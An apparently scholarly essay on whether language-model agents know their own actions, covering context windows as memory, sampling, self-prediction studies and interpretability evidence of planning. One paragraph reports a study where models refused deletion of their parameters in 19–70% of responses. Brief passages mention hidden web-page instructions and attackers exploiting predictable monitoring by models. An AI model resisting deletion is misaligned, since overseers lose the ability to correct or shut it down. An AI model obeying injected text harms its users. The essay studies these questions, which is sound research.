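A model that reports what it has already written is observing that text, unless the transcript counts as part of the model's own memory. If someone edits the model's earlier message and the software recomputes the cache, the model is in the same state as if it had written the edited version. It will report that version just as readily, although it may remark that the wording is unlike its own. A log showing the original message would give it a reason to correct only its report. Experiments with inserted text can show how often models notice unlikely wording, but a model can't notice an edit that it might equally well have written.

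An action in progress differs from past output because part of it is still to come. Suppose again that the agent has written the old file name but not the new one. If it says that it is renaming the file only because it announced this earlier, it is relying on a record, as it would with past output. But it can't read the new name if it hasn't yet written it anywhere. If an internal state already represents that name and is about to produce it, the agent may know what it is doing in some other way. The replay argument doesn't rule this out, because a copy that received the first half of the command from a developer would be in the same state and would write the same name with the same probability. The copy could be right about what it was now doing even if it wrongly thought it had written the first half.

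The agent needs the tool's reply to know whether the file has been renamed, but it may sometimes be able to say that it *is* renaming the file before the reply arrives. If it has issued a correct command in a folder it can write to, it seems to be in much the same position as the ordinary painter with a reliable tin. If the folder turns out to be read-only, its claim was false.

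## Whether the context window belongs to the agent or is a record outside it

The agent that renamed dateutils.py may rely on the earlier command in its context window when it reports that it renamed the file. If the context window is part of the agent, it is tempting to compare this to a person remembering that they posted a letter, which involves no observation. If the window is outside the agent, the agent seems to learn about its own action from a document, like a person who finds the receipt for the letter in a coat pocket.

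Whether the context window is inside or outside the agent can't by itself settle whether a model knows its own actions without observation. A person who tells from a tingle that their knee is bent relies on a sign, although the tingle is inside them. The shopper's list is outside him, but he doesn't read it to find out what he is doing.

### Four candidates for the agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a capacity missing from a bare model may appear in a larger system built around it. What the agent can know may therefore depend on how much of the system one counts as the agent.

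The smallest candidate for the agent is a single forward pass. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) write that the philosopher Jonathan Birch allows that each pass might have momentary mental states. But a single pass can't rename a file, because it produces probabilities for only one token.

The agent could be the network together with its sampling software, since the two can write a whole command. On this view the transcript is outside the agent, and the software feeds it back to the network at every step. The problem is that one network can serve many conversations at once. It may be renaming one user's file while writing another user's email, and only the text it receives keeps the two jobs apart.

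If the context window is part of the agent, the agent is tied to one conversation. Chalmers defends a view of this kind in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that people who chat with a language model are talking to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls such entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

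The largest candidate for the agent is the whole program. The agent's state, as Hydari and Iqbal define it, includes the user's goal, the conversation, stored memory, the available tools, and information about things like files and databases. The network receives only the part of this state that the software puts into its input. The whole program can rename a file because it includes the harness that runs the command. But needing a tool to act does not make the tool part of the agent, just as a painter's brush is not part of the painter. Even if the project's files counted as part of the agent, it would still have to check whether dateutils.py had moved.

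Asking the model which of these it is won't help much, because training can change the answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with different things. When trained to think of themselves as the whole agent, the models refused to have their parameters deleted in 19–70% of responses. Four of the five models tested refused less often than when they were trained to identify with their weights.

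For an action that lasts many tokens, the most natural choice of agent is the network together with its context window, since the window contains the request, the plan and the command. It is less clear whether the window is part of this agent or only something it constantly uses. Philosophers have argued for nearly thirty years over the same question about a notebook and the person who relies on it.

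### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

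Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook. They argue that it adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, as if one explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically like Otto but once wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the difference between their notebooks explains why the two men go to different places.

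Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person uses as part of the mind. They count Otto's notebook because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically trusts what he finds. He also wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it, but they are unsure whether belief requires this.

A critic may object that Otto has to *look* at his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that if Otto and the notebook form a single system, information passing between them doesn't come from outside it, so the access is "not perceptual at all". This would not satisfy Anscombe, because the notebook entry is a separately describable sign. Otto can say that the page has "53rd Street" on it in blue ink without saying where the museum is, while Inga has no such sign to describe. Otto may be so used to the notebook that he gives the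 address as directly as she does, but if he holds up the page when asked how he knows, he is relying on a sign.

Even if Otto's notebook is his memory, it gives him only speculative knowledge of where the museum is, because neither his notebook nor Inga's memory causes the museum to be on 53rd Street.

### The conditions applied to a context window

The context window is more constantly available than Otto's notebook, which he doesn't have with him in the shower, because the network can't produce a token without its input.

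Access is also easy, though not perfect. Attention can reach any earlier position, but Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the text grows. Many current Claude models accept a million tokens, and the model may miss a command near the start of such a long transcript. This need not disqualify the window as part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers describe a woman whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her mind, and they still credit her with beliefs if she can retrieve them without a struggle.

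The context window as a whole fails the condition of automatic trust. Otto wrote everything in his notebook himself, whereas the window also contains users' messages, files and web pages. An agent that trusted all of it would obey any instruction a stranger hid on a web page. Anthropic tells developers to send a file only in a tool result if the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust it. The model's own earlier messages are more plausibly part of its memory. The agent normally continues from a command it has issued without checking whether it did issue it, although models sometimes reread and correct their own reasoning.

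Requiring past acceptance would separate text the model wrote from text a developer put in its turn. Only the model's own text is there because the model produced it. (Producing a word isn't quite accepting it, since the software may have picked "copy" when the network gave "rename" a higher probability.) If memory requires past acceptance, the developer's text is not part of the agent's memory, but by the replay argument the agent has no internal record that would show this. If it doesn't, a developer can give the agent a false memory just by typing. Clark and Chalmers raise the same question about a notebook that someone has tampered with, and say such cases may have no definite answer.

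### Using something and having it as a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerve cells make muscles contract, but they aren't part of the muscles. A transcript could likewise affect every token the agent writes without being part of the agent.

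In their view, whether something is part of a mind depends on what kind of process goes on in it. They propose that thinking must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook fail this test, because they name a street only by the conventions of English.

Clark and Chalmers can reply that they don't infer membership from coupling alone. On their view, information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding what someone does, and easy, constant and trusted access lets it play that role. Adams and Aizawa object that someone could also carry a rock everywhere, use it a lot and trust it. This seems unfair, since a rock contains no information about museums to trust. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams (a different Adams) and Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they add the condition that the system as a whole must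 take responsibility for its meaningful activity. An agent would partly meet this condition if it found a contradiction between its plan and its command and treated it as its own mistake to correct.

Adams and Aizawa present their view as an empirical claim that brains process information differently from notebooks and DVD players. The answer could therefore be different for language models, because the cached states are part of the network's own processing. But the words still get their meaning from convention. By Adams and Aizawa's standard, only the cached states could belong to the agent, and the stored text would be a record of the conversation.

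### Text that directs and text that records

When the agent writes "I will rename dateutils.py to date_utils.py", it uses that sentence in later forward passes to produce the command, as the shopper uses his list to fill his basket. After the command succeeds, the agent may write "Renamed dateutils.py to date_utils.py" in a log. This line, like the detective's list, has to match what happened.

One sentence can both guide an agent's action and record it. Suppose the agent writes "Renaming dateutils.py to date_utils.py" in a progress file just before it issues the command. It can use the line to get the new name right as it writes the command, and an hour later it can use the line as evidence of what it did. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which describes how Claude can keep files between conversations, recommends a progress log of what the agent has done and what comes next.

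If the line and the action differ, the right correction depends on whether the line is a plan or a record. Suppose the agent mistypes the command and the file is now called date_util.py. If the line is a plan, the mistake is in the command, and the agent should rename the file again. If the line is a record, it is false and the agent should rewrite it, but the test will still fail if the agent does nothing else.

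A written plan can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Before issuing the command, the agent may discover that a second program loads the file under its old name, and sensibly make a copy instead. This isn't a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake for the shopper to skip the butter if he decides it isn't worth buying. But anyone who later reads the plan as a record of what the agent did will think that the old file is gone.

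An interruption can cause the same confusion. If the session ends after the agent writes the line but before it issues the command, the next session will find "Renaming dateutils.py to date_utils.py" and won't be able to tell from that line whether the job is done. Anthropic advises marking a feature as complete only after a full check that it works, which keeps the log reliable as a record. A plan doesn't need the same check, because it can be unfinished without being false.

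So whether the agent is observing its action depends more on how it uses the line than on whether the line is in its context window or in a file on another computer.

### Deleted, summarised and inherited transcripts

Suppose the agent reasons that it should rename the file rather than edit the test, because three other tests expect the new name. It writes only the command, and the user then asks why it renamed the file. By default, GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but OpenAI models released before them don't. An earlier model would have to answer from the command and whatever else remains. It might well give the right reason, since it can look at the other tests again, but it would be working out the reason anew.

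If the context window is part of the agent, this deletion of old reasoning is a kind of forgetting, but its timing is strange. According to Anthropic, developers using Claude models that drop old reasoning must still return it along with a tool's result. The agent therefore still has its reasons when the command's result arrives, but it loses them when the user sends a new message, even if that message is "Why did you do that?"

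Long transcripts cause a different problem. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how Claude replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary it writes. Developers can keep recent turns word for word and write their own instructions for the summary. Replacing the transcript this way is like Otto copying the useful parts of a full notebook into a new one and throwing the old one away. If he copies "go to the museum" as "went to the museum", he has turned a plan into a record and has no original to check it against. The agent can make the same mistake by summarizing "rename the file" as "renamed the file", and it might trust that error more than a stranger's because it wrote the summary itself.

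OpenAI replaces a long history with an encrypted item that isn't meant to be human-readable. If the agent then misreports what it did, a user can check its report against the files or a saved copy of the old transcript, but not against the item the agent relied on.

Files that carry notes from one session to the next look much more like outside records. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins with an empty context window, and the software then loads notes that Claude wrote in earlier sessions, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. A short note near the top enters the context window without Claude doing anything, but Claude would have to open the file to read line 250. With the memory tool, Claude has to request even the first line, and the text comes back as a tool result, like the contents of any other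 file.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats stored information as inactive until the software puts it into the context window. Such information can still be part of the agent's memory, since Inga's belief about the museum is also inactive most of the time. Clark and Chalmers care about whether the agent reliably finds the information when it needs it. The instructions that come with Anthropic's memory tool seem designed to ensure this. They tell Claude to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context could disappear at any moment.

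But the developer's application stores these files and can change them. Two agents can also share all or part of a memory store, which *Position* (2025) notes in arguing that language model agents are not normal agents. An agent that finds "renamed dateutils.py" in a shared file may report that it renamed the file when another agent did. People don't normally remember other people's actions as their own. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats such memory as an external structure that takes over work from the model's internal computation. This seems the better description of a file that the agent has to open and that others can edit.

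More than one model can also continue the same transcript. Anthropic says that software may switch from one Claude model to another partway through a conversation, for example after a refusal, and that another company's model can take a turn. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the software leaves that reasoning out when Opus takes over and restores it when Fable returns. Fable can therefore use part of the record that Opus can't.

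Suppose Fable writes "I will rename the file" and Opus writes the command. Opus can carry out the plan as the shopper carries out his wife's list, and may know what it is now doing as well as if the plan had been its own. But if Opus later says "I decided to rename the file", whether this is true depends on what "I" refers to. It is false if "I" refers to the network that produced the sentence.

Birch would say that "I" refers to nobody in the conversation, because only a written record connects its parts. He compares this to one doctor taking over from another. Keeling and Street reply that, unlike two doctors, two running copies of the same model are functional duplicates. For conversations that involve different models, they argue that the character in a chat arises between the user and the models, not inside any one model. The conversation records the character's mental states, so several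 models can sustain one character. On this view, the character did decide to rename the file. Their argument relies on Daniel Dennett's view, which many philosophers reject, that a system has mental states if attributing them is an efficient and accurate way to predict its behavior.

Even if they are right, Opus had to get the fact about the decision from the transcript. It also computed its own internal states from that text, so it received nothing that Fable had computed but not written down. If Opus can explain the plan as well as Fable could, the explanation probably didn't depend on anything that only Fable had.

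## Whether random sampling stops a model knowing its next action

Before the agent writes the first word of a command, that word isn't in its context window, so the agent can't know it by reading. One can argue that it can't know the word in any other way either. The forward pass ends in a probability for each possible token, and the sampling software picks one using a random number that the network never receives. By this argument, since a language model acts only by producing tokens, it can't know what it will do until it has done it and read the result.

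This is right about single tokens, within limits that simple mathematics can state exactly. It is much less convincing about actions.

### What the random number hides

If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the network's score for token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

Dividing the scores by a low temperature widens the gaps between them, so the most likely token gets more of the probability. The software then draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a token, with each token's chance of being picked equal to its probability.

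Someone trying to name the token before the draw may know the text, the network and every probability, but they don't know *u*. If they guess token *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, they will be right with probability Σ *q<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>*. This is a weighted average of the tokens' probabilities, so it can't be higher than the largest of them, which they can reach by always naming the most likely token. The same limit applies to the model, whatever its activations contain, because *u* doesn't influence them.

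Suppose the agent will begin its command with "rename" with a probability of 0.5, "copy" with 0.3 and "edit" with 0.2. Someone who always guesses "rename" will be right half the time. A perfect duplicate of the agent that made its own random draw would match it only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), so the duplicate would predict the next word less accurately than someone who always guesses "rename".

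At many steps, random sampling adds almost no uncertainty about the next token. Once the agent has written most of the new file name, for example, the next token may have a probability of 0.999. A prediction of that token will be wrong one time in a thousand. This is hardly a reason to deny that anyone could know the token in advance, since the postcard writer also runs a small risk that the pen is dry.

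### Knowing the act but not the words

Suppose the agent writes a hundred tokens, and at each step the most likely token has a probability of 99%. The chance that the software picks the most likely token every time is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Any other text contains at least one token that had a probability of 1% or less, so the probability of that whole text is at most 1%. The best prediction of the exact text is therefore wrong about 63% of the time.

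But most of these differences may not affect what the agent does. It might write "so the test can load it" instead of "so that the test can load it", and rename the file either way. The probability of an act is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would count as doing it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) writes this as π(*x*) = Σ *P*(*y*), summing over every response *y* that a program reads as outcome *x*. If only one in a thousand of the less likely tokens would lead the agent to do something other than rename the file, the risk at each step is about 1 in 100,000, and over a hundred steps it is about 1 in 1,000. The agent will almost certainly rename the file, even though nobody could predict its exact wording.

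This fits Anscombe's view that people know their actions under some descriptions and not others. The postcard writer may not know whether their next word will be "rainy" or "wet", but they still know that they are telling their sister about the weather. So the random draw doesn't by itself prevent a model from knowing its next action, if it would perform that action under nearly any draw.

Describing an action more broadly helps less when one token decides what the action is. A user might ask the agent whether to delete an old file and tell it to reply with one word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45, the agent could know that it is about to answer the question, but not that it is about to recommend deleting the file. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two similar-looking database queries, one that selects only active customers and one that selects both active and pending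 customers.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls such points forking tokens, and suggests that unexpected ones might mean that the model has not planned its answer and that sampling determines the outcome token by token. That is possible, but a fork could also occur if the model had represented both outcomes in advance.

Some forks have serious consequences. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) examined whether models complied with a request or refused it when the software used five different seeds, the numbers that start its random generator. At a temperature of 1, the decision changed for 12–24% of prompts, depending on the model. For the rest, the model did the same thing every time, usually refusing. (Even at temperature 0, 5–12% of decisions changed, partly because of numerical differences and partly because the judge that classified the answers was inconsistent.)

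An act can be nearly certain without the model knowing it is coming. The network outputs probabilities only for the next token, and these may carry little information about the act. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that "move left" and "move right" begin with the same token. For the model to know which way it was about to move, its activations would also need to contain information about the second word. An outside observer could run the agent a thousand times and learn that it almost always moves left, but the agent may not have computed this at any step.

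Sampling can also settle a model's action earlier, while the model is writing out its reasoning. Gu and colleagues note that a reasoning model may have already committed to an answer in its reasoning by the time it gives its final answer. The final answer is then easy to predict, but the model can predict it by reading what it has already written.

### Decoding without chance, and hidden seeds

Software can avoid the random draw by always choosing the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The network's scores then determine the token, so the largest probability no longer limits how well anyone can predict it. In practice, a server may process a request alongside different requests each time, which slightly changes the rounding. Hydari and Iqbal explain that this can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

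Given the same text, the network computes the same scores whether the software decodes greedily or samples. Suppose that at the 0.5/0.3/0.2 fork its activations represent "rename" as what it is about to write. That representation would be right every time with greedy decoding but only half the time with sampling. Whether the model knows what it is about to write would then depend partly on a setting outside it, much as the painter's knowledge depends on what is really in the tin.

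A fixed seed makes the whole run repeatable without giving the model any more information. The software usually gets *u* from a pseudo-random generator, a program that always produces the same numbers from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same text and the same seed will write the same tokens if their calculations also match exactly. An engineer who knows the seed could therefore work out every token in advance, but the model couldn't, even though its next word was already settled, because it has no access to the seed. So whether the process is random or deterministic makes no difference to what the model knows about its next word.

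Gu and colleagues found that strong models can convert a random number they are given into a choice with the right probabilities. If a developer writes such a number into the prompt, a strong model could therefore work out what it will do before doing it, like a person who tosses a coin and then acts on the result.

Without such a number, models are poor at choosing randomly. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time Gu and colleagues asked it for a random number from 1 to 100. They also told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, each with equal probability. An attacker who learned the models' habits and attacked the server they inspected least would succeed 96.6–99.9% of the time, compared with 75% if the models chose truly at random. Strong models could identify the right strategy but did not follow it. A model that said it was equally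 likely to inspect any of the servers would be wrong about its own action, and the random draw would not be the cause of the error.

### Unsteady hands and identical packets

Human movement also varies in ways that people can't predict. No two of the postcard writer's letters have exactly the same shape, but the writer still knows what they are writing. Small variations in a model's wording are similar. The comparison fails where sampling could lead to either of two different answers, because an unsteady hand will make a "yes" untidy but hardly ever turn it into a "no".

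A better comparison for a fork is a shopper taking one of several identical packets of butter. The shopper knows beforehand that they intend to take a packet. They don't know which one they will take, but they don't yet intend to take any particular one. Likewise, the agent at the 0.5/0.3/0.2 fork may not yet intend to rename the file rather than copy it, in which case it has no such intention to know about.

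The shopper and the model differ once the pick has happened. As the shopper reaches for the packet on the left, they can normally say that they are taking that one, and on Anscombe's view they don't find this out by observation. The model has to receive the chosen token as input before anything it computes can reflect the choice. If the sampling software counted as part of the agent, the pick would happen inside the agent, but the network would still have to receive the result. However, it needs this only for the token that decides between the options. Once "copy" is in the text, the model may be able to represent the rest of the command before writing it.

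An unlucky draw might also cause a model to make a mistake in performance, like the person who announces Button A and presses Button B. Suppose the agent has announced that it will rename the file. It gives "mv", the command that renames files, a probability of 98%, and "cp", which copies them, 2%. The software picks "cp". If the agent notices, it should correct what it did, for instance by removing the old file, rather than change its announcement and say that it had meant to make a copy.

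A low probability alone doesn't make an action a mistake. An agent that gives "delete" a probability of 10% at some point will write it in about one run in ten, and the probabilities don't show whether those runs are slips or just things the agent rarely does. People sometimes do unusual things on purpose. Calling the draw a mistake requires evidence, in the text or the activations, that the agent intended something else.

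### Whether sampling can be choosing

A more sweeping objection is that a system that draws its words at random doesn't choose them, and so has no actions to know. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes this part of an argument that language models can't be morally responsible. Keshet holds that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to what it does. To do that, it must be able to take its actions as its own, and its internal states must mean something to it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C means something only to the people who read it, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is broken rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like thermometers in this way.

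Keshet argues that a model's ability to answer the same prompt differently doesn't show that it chooses among alternatives, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". On this view, an action is free because it belongs to the agent, not because it is hard to predict. Keshet says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick one. These models usually select the most likely or consistent line, which Keshet distinguishes from recognising that it gives the better reason.

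Keshet is right that adding a random number generator to a thermostat wouldn't make it an agent, but this doesn't show that randomness destroys agency. The best reply starts from compatibilism, the view that an action can be free if it has the right kind of cause, such as the agent's responsiveness to reasons. The random draw only selects among options to which the network has already assigned probabilities. Suppose the agent learns that three other tests expect the new file name, and this makes it much more likely to rename the file. If the model chooses anything, it does so when it sets those probabilities.

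Keshet accepts the compatibilist's standard but argues that models don't meet it because statistical correlations govern their behaviour. This doesn't settle the matter, since we can also describe a person's decision in terms of nerve cells without showing that the person had no reasons. Whether a model's behaviour responds to reasons is partly an empirical question, which we can investigate by changing the reasons. Keshet also says that training doesn't involve sampling, but some training does. *Sample What You Say* analyses a method that samples a group of responses from the model and then adjusts the model according to their outcomes.

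Keshet can still insist that a reason must be a reason *for the model*, and that no change in the model's behaviour could prove that it is. That is a serious disagreement about what it takes for a state to have meaning, but it would arise even if the software always picked the most likely token.

### How well models predict their own output

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of self-prediction on models that are now old. They asked a model how it would answer a prompt, such as what the second character of its answer would be, and it had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They then gave it the prompt and compared its prediction with what it wrote. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6%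 to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues also trained models on each other's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6% when predicting GPT-4o. They concluded that each model had access to information about itself that the other lacked.

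Those tests used a temperature of 0, so random sampling could not have stopped the models from predicting their answers. A further test used a temperature of 1 and compared the models' predictions with how often they gave each answer. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict that the second letter will be "a" 70% of the time. On a task of this kind, training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, had an error of 21.3. The training examples had included only the most likely answers, not their probabilities. This result is impressive because nobody could know more than the probabilities without the random number. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses a similar standard in one of its tasks, asking a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly and checking this against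 several sampled answers.

The models couldn't usefully predict features of their longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write or the length of a response. GPT-4o couldn't even predict the third word of its own output better than by always guessing the most common answer. Greedy decoding completely determined that word, so randomness can't explain the failure.

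Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, challenged Binder's conclusion, pointing out that a model might predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. They tested 21 open models, without extra training, on which of two sentences was grammatical and which of two words better continued a text. They then compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave to the same sentences and words. Similar models predicted each other better, but once the researchers took similarity into account, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In the grammar test, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Random sampling can't explain these results either, since the researchers measured probabilities directly instead of sampling words.

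In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to their access to their own learned concepts. But he doesn't think these results show that models are aware of how they process anything. He also describes an earlier test, similar to arbitrary picking, in which models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would use. They did only slightly better than chance.

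More recent models can sometimes predict a word they haven't written. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked ten models to name a particular word in the answer they would give to a question, again at temperature 0 and without written reasoning. The models were exactly right between 38.2% and 60.4% of the time, with Llama 3.3 70B doing best. The paper's main text says the task covered the first ten words, but its appendix says only the first three. This matters because a model can predict its first word just by starting to answer.

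Naphade and colleagues also gave models 196 ethical dilemmas and asked how likely they would be to choose each of two actions after reasoning step by step. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its later, reasoned answers more closely than its immediate answers did. Naphade and colleagues infer that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. However, a question that mentions careful reasoning might lead the model to answer more carefully. They found that the question made a smaller model's attention spread more widely over the text, which fits this explanation quite well. Across their tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models did, but the comparison didn't adjust for how similar the models were, so Song's objection still applies.

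Two other experiments from 2026 found no such advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters each to judge claims about their own behaviour. Neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same claims. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked twelve models how often they would do things such as give up a correct answer when a user objected. These are broad behaviours, so small differences in wording shouldn't matter. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well, at 0.28. When a high rate would have been harmful, the models also predicted lower rates for themselves than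 for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report a property of a single answer because the forward pass that produces the answer represents that property. No single forward pass represents a rate across many situations. This would explain why training helped Binder's models predict the second letter of an answer, while the twelve models knew so little about their own habits.

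Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show practical knowledge, because the prediction plays no part in producing the answer. The model makes the prediction in one context and gives the answer in another. In Anscombe's terms, the prediction is an estimate of the future, even if the model is better placed than anyone else to make it. A test for practical knowledge would have to find a state in the run that produces the action, and show that changing that state changes what the model does.

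## Evidence that models represent words before writing them

Researchers have searched language models' activations for representations of words the models have not yet written, then changed those representations to see whether the output changed. Many of these experiments use rhyming couplets, because the first line restricts how the second can end. If a model's activations represent the rhyming word before the second line begins, the model can't have learned that word by reading its own output.

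### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small, usually very simple program that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations at the end of the first line of each of a thousand poems and train the probe to predict the last word of the second line. If the probe then does well on new poems, the activations contain information about that word.

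The model may not use this information, however. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model doesn't need a plan to continue the series. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a probe may also itself compute the later word from other information in the activations.

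Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing that state during a run. In activation patching, they replace the activations at one position with those from a run on a different text. In steering, they add a vector to the activations, such as the average difference between activations for lines that end in "-ight" and lines that end in "-ain". If the next line ends with a different rhyme, the state at that position can affect the rhyme. Interventions can also mislead, since a large change may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

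Hanna and Ameisen say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at "Texas", and this may help it to write "Austin" two tokens later. That is only forward planning. For backward planning, the representation would also have to lead the model to write "is", which is unlikely, since the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital. Backward planning is closer to what Anscombe described, because it involves writing one thing in order to write another.

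### Preparing for later tokens

In *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), researchers copied a single internal state of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from one text into another. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", so they copied the state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt to see whether the model would write "New York City" there too. This worked best when they trained the second prompt to bring the information out. They then recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a method based only on which tokens usually follow which. Accuracy was almost as high two tokens further on. But they tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and success depended heavily on how confident the model was.

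Training a model to predict the next token can also teach it to prepare for later ones, as Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Later positions use the results of earlier ones, so when a model predicts a later token badly, training also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions. A model can therefore learn to compute something now because it will be useful later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Under their alternative, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the information that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones.

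To separate these explanations, they trained some models without the adjustments to earlier positions. On an artificial task that required preparation, these models did little better than always answering zero, while ordinary models did well. The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, had an average prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without the adjustments. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33. So GPT-2 relied mostly on breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, although the largest they tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

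### The carrot and the rabbit

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes the best-known experiment on planning. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised its line, choosing one sensible word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

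Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate part of Claude's computation using 30 million "features". Many of these respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features contributed to "rabbit" and found that an important group was active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later helped produce the last word.

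The second network is only an approximation, so the researchers tested this explanation by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude became more likely to end the line with "habit". They also tried suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" from another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the predicted last word only when they did it at the line break.

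The "rabbit" features also affected the middle of the line, as Claude planned backward from the ending. They activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit "habit", and one resulting line was "His hunger was a powerful habit". Hunger can be called a habit directly, but comparing it to a rabbit requires a word such as "like", so Claude needed different words to reach each ending.

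The researchers then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when they added "green" and described a lone white rabbit when they added "rabbit", even though neither word rhymes with "light".

The 70% figure measures how often Claude writes towards a word the researchers inserted, not how often it plans on its own. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about Claude's ordinary behaviour, because Claude had computed that representation itself.

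### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always wrote "a".

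In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is". When the researchers set these features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". In cases where a model had wrongly favoured "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. The changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because models write "a" by default.

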